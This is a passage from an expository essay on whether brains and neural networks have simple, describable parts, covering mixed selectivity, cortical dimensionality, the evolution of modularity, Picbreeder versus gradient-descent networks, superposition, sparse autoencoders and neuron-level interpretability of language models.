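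Researchers analysed 237 neurons recorded during this experiment. One neuron responded when object C came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly when A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only after C. These neurons are hard to label because their response to one aspect of the task depends on the others.

But this kind of mixing makes their signals more useful to other neurons. For example, a single artificial neuron cannot compute XOR from two binary inputs a and b alone. It can if another neuron supplies the product ab, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

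The researchers measured dimensionality by estimating how many ways a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could divide the 24 conditions into two groups. When they added enough relabelled copies of the recorded neurons, the population reached 24 dimensions, the maximum for 24 conditions. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task reached fewer than eight. Dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, which suggests that the extra dimensions help, but nobody removed the mixing to see whether the monkeys did worse.

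The experimenters' three variables (first object, second object and task) still describe every condition in this experiment. But they don't provide a simple description of the neurons, because describing a neuron with an arbitrary mixture of preferences requires a separate table of its 24 responses.

In one experiment, mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose whether to turn left or right. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that silencing activity in a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas impaired their choices. Neurons that encoded the combination of cues were spread across the back of the cortex, more densely in some places than others, with no sharp boundary. Because the silencing affected whole areas, it does not show how much these neurons in particular contributed.

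### Many dimensions in the visual cortex

The visual cortex handles far more varied inputs than the heading ring. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) analysed the responses of about 10,000 neurons in awake mice to 2,800 natural images. The variance along the nth principal axis was roughly proportional to 1/n. If this held exactly for 2,800 axes, the first ten would account for 34% of the variance, so a ten-variable summary would miss most of it. The first hundred would account for 61%, with the remaining 39% spread over the other 2,700.

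Natural images have a power law of their own, but the slow 1/n decline remained after the researchers altered the images to remove it, so the decline was not just a property of the photographs. One proposed explanation is that the brain uses as many dimensions as it can without letting tiny changes in an image cause large changes in activity. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, argue that such sensitivity would do less harm than people thought, and that the pattern instead reflects the best balance between using little energy and carrying a lot of information.

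*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes that the decline is this slow. It used new methods to separate signal from noise and found that variance falls more steeply after the early axes, which would make the activity substantially lower-dimensional. Models also predicted activity along the early axes over 25% better than they predicted individual neurons. This is some reason for optimism, since a population can be easier to describe than the neurons in it.

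Another reanalysis, *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, estimated about 150 dimensions. Its method allows for curved surfaces, and its result agreed with the participation ratio, so the high count does not come from measuring a simple curve with straight axes, as in the imaginary ring. A hundred and fifty variables would be far fewer than 10,000 neurons, but still too many for a person to keep in mind.

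Brain scans show a similarly slow decline in variance across dimensions in people. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance follows a power law across four orders of magnitude, and that people largely share the same dimensions. A description of this activity might therefore need many dimensions and still apply across people.

### How much the task limits what researchers see

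When the mouse reanalysis used only 32 of the 2,800 images, the estimated number of dimensions fell from about 150 to about 15. The neurons were the same, but they had fewer different images to respond to.

Gao and Ganguli make a general argument of this kind in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*. Neural activity usually changes smoothly, so nearby moments or similar movements produce similar activity. Roughly, and leaving out a constant,

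number of dimensions ≤ (L₁/ℓ₁) × (L₂/ℓ₂) × …,

where each L is the range of one task variable, and each ℓ is how far that variable has to change before the activity looks substantially different.

If a monkey's reaches last 600 milliseconds and its brain activity changes substantially every 100 milliseconds, there are about six distinguishable moments. If the reaches cover a full circle and the activity changes substantially every 90°, there are about four distinguishable directions. The activity can then have at most about 24 dimensions (6 × 4), even if researchers record a million neurons.

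If researchers find 20 dimensions, the task and the smoothness of the activity explain nearly all of the apparent simplicity. Recording more neurons would not help much, so they should try a richer task. If they find only three, something about the circuit probably keeps the activity simpler than the task requires. If the important patterns are spread across many neurons, researchers can recover them from a fairly small sample of neurons, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's complexity.

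A low number of dimensions is therefore weak evidence that a brain area is simple, unless researchers compare it with the number the task allows. The ring and the torus are more convincing because theorists predicted their shapes, and the shapes persisted when outside input changed or disappeared. In the prefrontal experiment, the dimensionality reached 24, the most the task allowed, so a richer task might have revealed more dimensions.

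### Activity across the whole brain

Researchers usually record from areas they already expect to be involved in a task, which can make functions look more localised than they are. The International Brain Laboratory instead recorded across most of the mouse brain, using the same task and methods throughout. In the task, an image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, some of which combined signals from several neurons. Of the 621,733 units, 75,708 passed strict tests for single, well-isolated neurons.

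Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Signals about the image were much rarer. When the researchers held other variables constant, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished images on the left from images on the right, and even in the areas with the most such neurons, the share was at most about 10%. These figures may understate the role of visual areas, because many of the recorded neurons probably respond to parts of the visual field where no image appeared.

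The areas also responded at different times. Signals about the image reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but took 100 to 120 milliseconds to become strong in several midbrain and hindbrain areas. Activity thus followed a recognisable visual pathway before spreading much more broadly.

A brain area may carry signals about turning the wheel without helping to decide which way to turn it. A signal about movement may be a copy of a command issued elsewhere, just as many transistors in the microprocessor follow a clock they do not control. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing areas with decision-related activity has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. Other areas may have compensated, or the silenced area may never have been needed. Recordings alone cannot show whether an area contributes to the decision, however many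 neurons they cover.

### Areas with one job and areas with many

The best-known evidence for specialised areas in the human brain comes from face recognition. Part of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, and damage nearby can leave people unable to recognise familiar faces. In 2012, doctors passed a small current through electrodes over this area in a patient with epilepsy. The patient saw the face of the person in front of him change, while other objects looked much the same.

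Researchers have also compared neighbouring areas. In healthy volunteers, magnetic pulses over a face-selective area further back made it harder to tell faces apart, but not bodies or objects. Pulses over a body-selective area impaired only judgements about bodies, and pulses over an object-selective area impaired only judgements about objects. This is much stronger evidence of specialisation than greater activity on a scan. A general effect on all visual tasks would not explain this pattern, and neither would one task being unusually easy to disrupt.

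The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues that each brain area contributes to many functions and each function depends on many areas, so he divides the brain into networks that overlap and change with the situation, rather than by function. The amygdala, for example, is best known for its role in fear, but it also contributes to attention and to judging what is valuable. Its role at any moment depends on the areas it is interacting with, so no fixed label would describe it adequately.

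The face experiments are compatible with much of this, because an area can be essential for recognising faces and still work with others to judge a person's mood or remember their name. There is sharper disagreement about whether an area can be described separately from the rest of the brain. Simon's nearly decomposable systems allow weak interactions between modules, so modules can overlap somewhat and still be described separately. But if an area's contribution changes substantially depending on which other areas it is working with, a separate description will give wrong predictions when the situation changes.

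Experiments on rats show how a brain area can seem to have different jobs in different tests. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trained rats in a new skill and then destroyed their motor cortex. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the rats performed the task exactly as before. The researchers had assumed that learned movements come from the motor cortex, but the rats needed it to learn the skill, not to carry it out.

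The same laboratory later removed the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the brain. The rats still walked and groomed normally but lost movements they had learned, including one that an animal might have performed 30,000 times (Harvard Gazette, 2025). This result separates natural from learned movements rather cleanly, but it does not show how the striatum produces the learned ones or what the motor cortex contributes while the rat is learning.

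### Behaviours that resist mechanistic explanation

Ölveczky has since questioned whether breaking the brain into parts is the right way to study complex behaviour. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work*, published in The Transmitter in October 2026, he recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In both cases, he could follow signals from one group of cells to the next and see how a complicated computation was carried out in simpler steps. Work on the cortex then made him reconsider what understanding means. Many complex behaviours have not been explained this way, and Ölveczky suggests that they will need new approaches and perhaps a new concept of understanding.

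Research on motor cortex gives some support to this view. Researchers have found orderly rotations in its activity and clear effects when it is lesioned, but they still don't agree on what the area does. However, the lack of an explanation yet is not strong evidence that no simple one exists. The standard methods also failed on the microprocessor, which has an excellent mechanistic explanation, and the heading ring was only a theory for decades before anyone could test it in a fly.

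Researchers could also change what counts as understanding and settle for accurate prediction, using large AI models trained on recordings of brain activity. Neuroscientists are divided over whether such models will help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). A good model would let researchers test thousands of stimuli and interventions far more cheaply than in an animal. But unless they also found a simpler description of the model, they would have to explain the model as well as the brain.

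## When do networks become modular?

Part of the human cortex seems to specialise in faces, while signals about a coming movement appear almost everywhere in a mouse's brain. Nobody designs modules into a brain or an ordinary trained network, so if it has any, something about its evolution or training must have favoured them. Researchers have used simulations to find out what might favour modules. They have also found networks that do a task perfectly with no organisation a person can recognise.

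### Scoring the wiring

The usual score for modular wiring is Q, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For a network with m connections,

Q = sum over modules of [L/m − (d/2m)²],

where L is the number of connections inside a module and d is the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The squared term is the share of connections that would lie inside the module if someone cut every connection and rejoined the loose ends at random.

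Two triangles joined by one link have seven connections, six of which lie inside a triangle, a share of about 0.86. Each triangle has 7 of the 14 connection ends, so the share expected by chance is (7/14)² + (7/14)² = 0.5. Q is the difference between the two shares, about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one module makes both shares 1, so Q is 0.

Researchers rarely know the modules beforehand, so they use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest Q. This search will find divisions with a fairly high Q even in random networks. It can also find a high Q in a network with no natural divisions, such as a ring of 100 neurons in which each connects only to its two neighbours. Cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten neurons leaves 90 of the 100 connections inside an arc. The share expected by chance is 0.1, so Q is 0.8, much higher than for the two triangles. Q is therefore more useful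 for comparing similar networks than for deciding whether one network is modular.

### Modular wiring and modular function

A network can have a high Q even if its modules don't do different jobs. The ring of 100 neurons, for example, might do a single job, such as tracking a heading. The standard evidence for modular function is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse.

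Function can also be modular when each neuron serves more than one task. Suppose a network needs a signal u for one task and an unrelated signal v for another, and two neurons have the activations p = u + v and q = u − v. Silencing either neuron harms both tasks. But an experimenter can remove only u by subtracting (p + q)/2, which equals u, from both activations, leaving v and −v. The two functions are therefore separable along directions that combine the neurons. A wiring diagram would probably not reveal this, because both neurons need connections to the parts that serve each task.

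### Goals that change

Simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually produces non-modular systems, although Simon expected evolution to favour nearly decomposable ones. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a network that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because so many possible mutations add a link between modules that at least one of these mutations almost always improves performance.

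In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon changed the goal as the networks evolved. One of their tasks used an eight-pixel "retina", on which certain patterns in the left or right half counted as objects. The goal could alternate between reporting whether both halves contained an object and whether either did. The two subproblems stayed the same, and only the way of combining their answers changed. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks evolved a module for each subproblem under such goals. When the goal changed, evolution quickly rewired the connections between the modules.

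Bacteria that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which gives this idea some support. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change this way, presenting the same subproblems in new combinations. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a pressure that does not depend on changing goals. Cells in different parts of an animal need different patterns of gene activity, and modules allow a new pattern to evolve without disturbing the old ones.

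### A price on connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. In its version of the retina task, networks had to report whether both halves contained an object. In half of the 100 simulations, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In the other half, selection also favoured networks with a lower wiring penalty, calculated by adding up the squared lengths of their connections. The penalty counted only 25% of the time, so performance mattered more.

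After 25,000 generations, Q was typically 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The most modular division of the network put the left and right inputs in different modules in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. Networks that had evolved with the cost also adapted faster when the goal changed from "both" to "either", typically taking 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

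Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many with high connection costs and low modularity, so selection for performance alone does little to favor modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular.

Penalizing connections raised Q even on a task with no separate subproblems, though Q was lower than on the original task. The network had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Modular wiring may therefore mean only that connections were penalized, so researchers have to check separately whether the modules do different jobs.

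Connections do seem to use a lot of resources in brains, where several studies suggest that evolution has kept the total length of wiring low. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) later showed that penalising connections can also produce modules within modules. But these networks were tiny, and they evolved by random mutation. An earlier study had found that penalising connection length made learning networks more modular, but the result did not reappear with other learning algorithms. Ordinary training does not penalise connection length, although some engineers now add such a penalty to make networks easier to understand.

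### Networks that learn many tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a single network of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks of the kind used in animal experiments, such as remembering a stimulus or choosing the stronger of two. Recurrent units feed back into one another, so they can hold information over time. After training, many units had formed clusters that were active in particular groups of tasks. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) shows twelve such clusters. When the network learned the tasks one after another instead of together, the units were much more mixed in which tasks they were active in. According to *Harnessing behavioral diversity to understand circuits for cognition* (2019), this also made them resemble neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

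Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that such networks carry out the tasks using dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns of activity that each do a particular job. For example, a network used the same ring attractor for several tasks that required remembering a direction. After learning one set of tasks, a network could learn a new task faster by reusing its motifs. Because tasks share motifs, a full description of the network could be much shorter than a separate description of every task. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that shared patterns of activity also appeared in two monkeys that switched between three tasks.

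The clusters Yang and colleagues found depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. They appeared with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, but not with tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tanh networks were not modular. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this by retraining both kinds of network on 11 of the tasks. They focused on two tasks with nothing obvious in common: responding in the opposite direction from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

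In the softplus network, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Saha and colleagues then looked for parts they could remove to impair one task and spare the other. They scored each attempt with an index that is higher for a cleaner double dissociation. Removing groups of units scored 0.59 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. But when they rotated the tanh network's activations and removed directions instead of units, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47.

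The tanh network thus resembles the example with p and q, where two functions share neurons but occupy separate directions. This is good evidence because the researchers removed the directions while the network was running and measured its performance on new trials. But the separation was less clean than in the softplus network, and the researchers had chosen tasks that should be easy to separate. Tasks that share a motif should be harder to separate, since removing the motif would impair all of them.

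### When variables get their own neurons

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington et al., 2022) proposes an explanation for why an activation function that cannot go negative would lead to specialised units. Neurons' firing rates cannot be negative, and firing uses energy. The paper shows that, under these limits, the code that uses the least energy gives each variable its own neurons if the variables are statistically independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) works out exactly when this happens in a simple linear network that has to reproduce its inputs perfectly.

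Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. A neuron that encodes s₁ alone has to add a baseline of 1 to avoid a negative firing rate, and so does a neuron for s₂. If energy is the average squared activity, these baselines cost 1² + 1² = 2. Now replace the two neurons with one that encodes s₁ + s₂. If both variables are sometimes −1 at once, this neuron needs a baseline of 2, which costs 4, so separate neurons are cheaper. If the sum never falls below −1.2, a baseline of 1.2 is enough. It costs only 1.44, so mixing is cheaper. (The energy spent on the variation itself is the same in both cases, and other neurons in the population can supply the information needed to tell s₁ from s₂.)

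The general condition for two variables is that

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here "min" is the lowest value in the data and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the two variables. Both variables have an average of zero, with signs chosen so that the minimum is no further from zero than the maximum. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, the cheapest code contains mixed neurons.

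The inequality always holds if the data include all four combinations of the two variables' extreme values, even when the variables are strongly correlated. Modularity depends mostly on whether these extremes can occur together. In one demonstration, removing a single data point from a corner of the range turned a modular code into a mixed one.

Dorrell and colleagues found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. They trained a network on images with one bright pixel to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With non-negative activations and an energy penalty, the hidden neurons specialised in one answer or the other. Removing the extreme combinations of the two answers from the training data led to mixed neurons, which encoded both. Correlating the answers to a similar degree while keeping the extremes caused less mixing.

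The theory also helps explain two experiments on grid cells that seem to conflict. In one, rewards rotated the cells' firing patterns, but the cells still encoded only position. In the other, the patterns warped towards the rewards. In both experiments, rewards were more likely in some places than others, but only the second made some combinations of position and reward impossible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks under similar conditions, the networks encoded position and reward in separate neurons unless every room had rewards in the same fixed places.

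Some apparent mixing may also come from variables that the experimenter did not measure. In another simulation, a network kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew of only two of the objects would see the neurons for the third as responding to a mixture of those two. Dorrell and colleagues do not think unmeasured variables explain all mixed selectivity in the brain, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about calling a neuron uninterpretable.

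The exact result assumes perfect reproduction of the inputs, which gives very rare combinations more influence than they probably have in practice. When the researchers allowed some error, the rarest combinations stopped influencing the network. The theory only partly fits ordinary artificial networks. ReLU keeps activations nonnegative, and engineers often penalise large weights but less often penalise activity. Without an activity penalty, training pushes a network less strongly to align its variables with individual neurons.

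### The same skull in two networks

Researchers have sometimes found separable functions among tangled neurons. But Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that many trained networks are disorganised at a deeper level. They call a representation fractured if the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that ought to vary independently affect each other. A network that counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another would have a fractured representation of counting. If the kind of object also affected the count, the representation would be entangled too.

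Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked favourites, and the site mutated the networks that had generated those favourites to make the next generation. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Because these are the only inputs, a picture of one neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything the neuron does.

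Kumar and colleagues compared a Picbreeder network that draws a skull with a network of the same architecture, which they trained by gradient descent from random weights to draw the same picture. The two networks draw skulls that look identical, but their neurons differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

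The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight made the skull open and close its mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture, but not in a meaningful way. The researchers chose which examples to print, but also published the full set.

They think the difference comes from how each network developed. The skull's ancestors became symmetric within the first 36 generations, long before they looked like skulls, and later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture. The fixed target may matter more than the search method, because an earlier study found that Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce a given image.

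The trained network might be tidy along rotated axes, like the tanh network, so Kumar and colleagues looked at the principal components of its activations and changed its weights in random directions. It still seemed disorganised. A stronger objection is that the comparison is rather unfair. People had picked the skull from a huge number of evolved images, and they tend to like symmetry, whereas the trained network was trained on one picture and rewarded only for matching it. Nothing in its training distinguished a symmetric skull from a collection of coloured pixels. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified network, and suggest trying it.

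The example shows that ordinary training can miss a simpler network even when one exists. So when researchers can't find a short description of a trained network, it may not have one.

### Can gradient descent find the tidier network?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues found that training can sometimes make networks at least partly modular. When they kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained its other weights, some neurons became symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns.

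The score came from changing each remaining weight slightly and having a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test images, even when they left as many weights as the new method. The new method scored above zero, and better optimisers raised its score. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each image and fell quickly with fewer or more layers. This measure is rough, because the model judges only whether the object is recognisable, but the results suggest that sparse wiring alone is not enough to make a network modular.

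Two of the authors of the original skull study took a different approach in Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained a second network alongside the first to compress its activations and reconstruct them. The first network then minimised

total loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this favours activations with short descriptions. On a Picbreeder butterfly, successful runs had more symmetric neurons than ordinary training produced, although the results varied with the random starting weights.

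Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether regularity helps a network learn. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With a standard penalty on large weights, the network typically needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the new penalty to its attention patterns cut this to 8,000. But without the penalty on large weights, one version of the new penalty, applied to MLP neurons, succeeded in only one of eight runs. The faster learning suggests that regular activations are useful, but it does not show that the transformer became modular.

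### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have tested the fractured-representation hypothesis directly in a large language model, and the behavioural evidence is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe how GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned a single way to add, or enough separate ways to cover the common cases.

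More recent evidence is also mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5, now an older model, followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that did not affect meaning. They also cite studies that found orderly curves in language models' activations for concepts such as colours and days of the week, which is what a unified representation might look like.

Saha and colleagues looked for modules in pretrained models more directly. They trained a linear map to separate a sentence's meaning from its grammar, using pairs of sentences that shared one but not the other. On new sentences, one set of directions mostly matched paraphrases and another mostly matched sentences with the same grammatical structure, although the same neurons contributed to both. They found a similar separation between content and artistic style in vision models. But unlike in their experiments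 on recurrent networks, they did not remove these directions and measure the effect on the models' performance, so it is unclear whether a language model processes meaning and grammar separately.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that how a model represents a topic may depend on how much data it has seen about it, with common topics represented in a unified way and rare ones in a fractured way. If they are right, interpretability studies that concentrate on familiar facts and simple grammar will make language models look more unified than they are.

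## Do single neurons in language models have clear jobs?

MLP neurons are the obvious place to look for simple parts in a language model. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought few neurons had a role a person could describe, and they built tools to replace neurons with something more readable. Starting in late 2025, several groups re-examined the neurons and found that many were readable.

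### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known puzzling neuron, in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) studied a small language model and judged that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

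Other early results were more mixed. Researchers at MATS, an AI safety training programme, looked for over 100 features in seven language models. Early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, but middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a network has to store three features, a, b and c, in two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative. It can space the features 120° apart:

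a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. When only a is active, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for a and −0.5 for both b and c. The −0.5 readings are interference, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers a perfectly. If a and b are active together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for a and b are at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

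Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, works well for rare features because they are seldom active together. If three features are each independently active on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which a tiny network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. The network used superposition when the features were rare.

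Neither neuron in the toy case has a single meaning. Which features share a neuron is also arbitrary, because any features that seldom occur together can share one, so knowing one of a neuron's jobs would be little help in guessing the others. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons. For example, the neurons p = u + v and q = u − v in the previous section each respond to two signals, but together they store only those two signals, in directions at right angles, so the signals don't interfere.

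### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to recover the hidden directions before they can read it. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by rewriting the activations x in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Df + d.

The list f has many more entries than x, and each entry says how active one feature is. Each column of D is a feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

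|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total feature activity. In the toy case, the activations (1, 0) could mean a alone, but they also equal 2a + b + c. The total activity is 1 for the simpler reading and 4 for the other, so the penalty favours the simpler one.

Sparse autoencoders had some early success on InceptionV1. Researchers already knew that some of its neurons detect curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps. They also split some polysemantic neurons into more readable features.

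However, the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect and leaves out information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with the best reconstructions then available. The model usually became only about as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

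The features can also be misleading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two further faults: splitting, in which a feature breaks into several narrower ones, and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a snake feature covers that case. The general feature then looks simple but has exceptions missing from its label.

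Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the assumption that a direction has one meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to behave this way, so they may be unlike the directions the model normally uses. But they show that a dictionary of directions can be incomplete if it leaves out the strengths and combinations in which the directions occur.

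### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues suspected that neurons had performed worse than sparse autoencoders partly because the comparisons were unfair. An MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier circuit studies had often compared learned features with this output, in which every number mixes many neurons. In work first released in November 2025, Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, and the circuits they found in Llama 3.1 8B were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

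Their main test was subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They estimated each neuron's contribution to the preference for the correct verb, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and fixed all the others at their average activations. The score was

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

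where m is the strength of the preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 0 for nothing and 4.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone, to check that the preference disappeared. This catches a circuit that includes only one of two redundant mechanisms.

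About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. With a better method for estimating contributions, neuron circuits were as small and faithful as those built from autoencoder features. The sentences followed simple templates, so this was an easy case, but the result removed one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoder features to neurons.

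Arora and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. The model's top answer changed when they adjusted the strength of any group except the one for the general idea of a state. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

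These interventions are good evidence that the model looks up the state as a step toward naming its capital. They also show that single neurons can have identifiable effects, though the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense.

### One main job for most neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with smaller, related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

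A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models compute two weighted sums of their inputs, called the gate and the up value, and have the activation

SiLU(gate) × up,

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The up value can be positive or negative. If the gate is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76, so an up value of 3 produces an activation of about 5.3 and an up value of −3 produces about −5.3. These two extremes can occur on quite different inputs. Counting them separately is reasonable, because they push the residual stream in opposite directions, but it also means that a neuron with "one job" per pole may have two jobs.

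Cammarata thinks most remaining cases of apparent polysemanticity come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job spreads step by step to related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these might think the combination was arbitrary.

This approach can explain too much, because a patient researcher can connect almost any two concepts, even cats and cars, through a few intermediate steps. Watching a neuron acquire its jobs in order during training is more convincing. Cammarata did this with some of the least readable neurons in a retrained InceptionV1, and they expanded to related things instead of jumping between unrelated ones. Even so, a neuron's history may be easier to understand than the result, since a full description of the "iy" neuron still has to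 list the phrases it picked up.

### InceptionV1 revisited

Cammarata helped write the 2020 study that made the case for superposition in InceptionV1, and now thinks that case was based on a misreading of the evidence. The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it detects V shapes. It therefore also responds to foxes' pointed faces and jets of flame, while round shapes activate its negative pole. The older methods generated images to activate the neuron as much as possible, and these images tended to include whiskers and fur because the training data contained so many cats and dogs.

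The 2020 study also described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could supposedly recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads out that combination. According to 高, the "dog" neurons actually detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including both cars and dogs.

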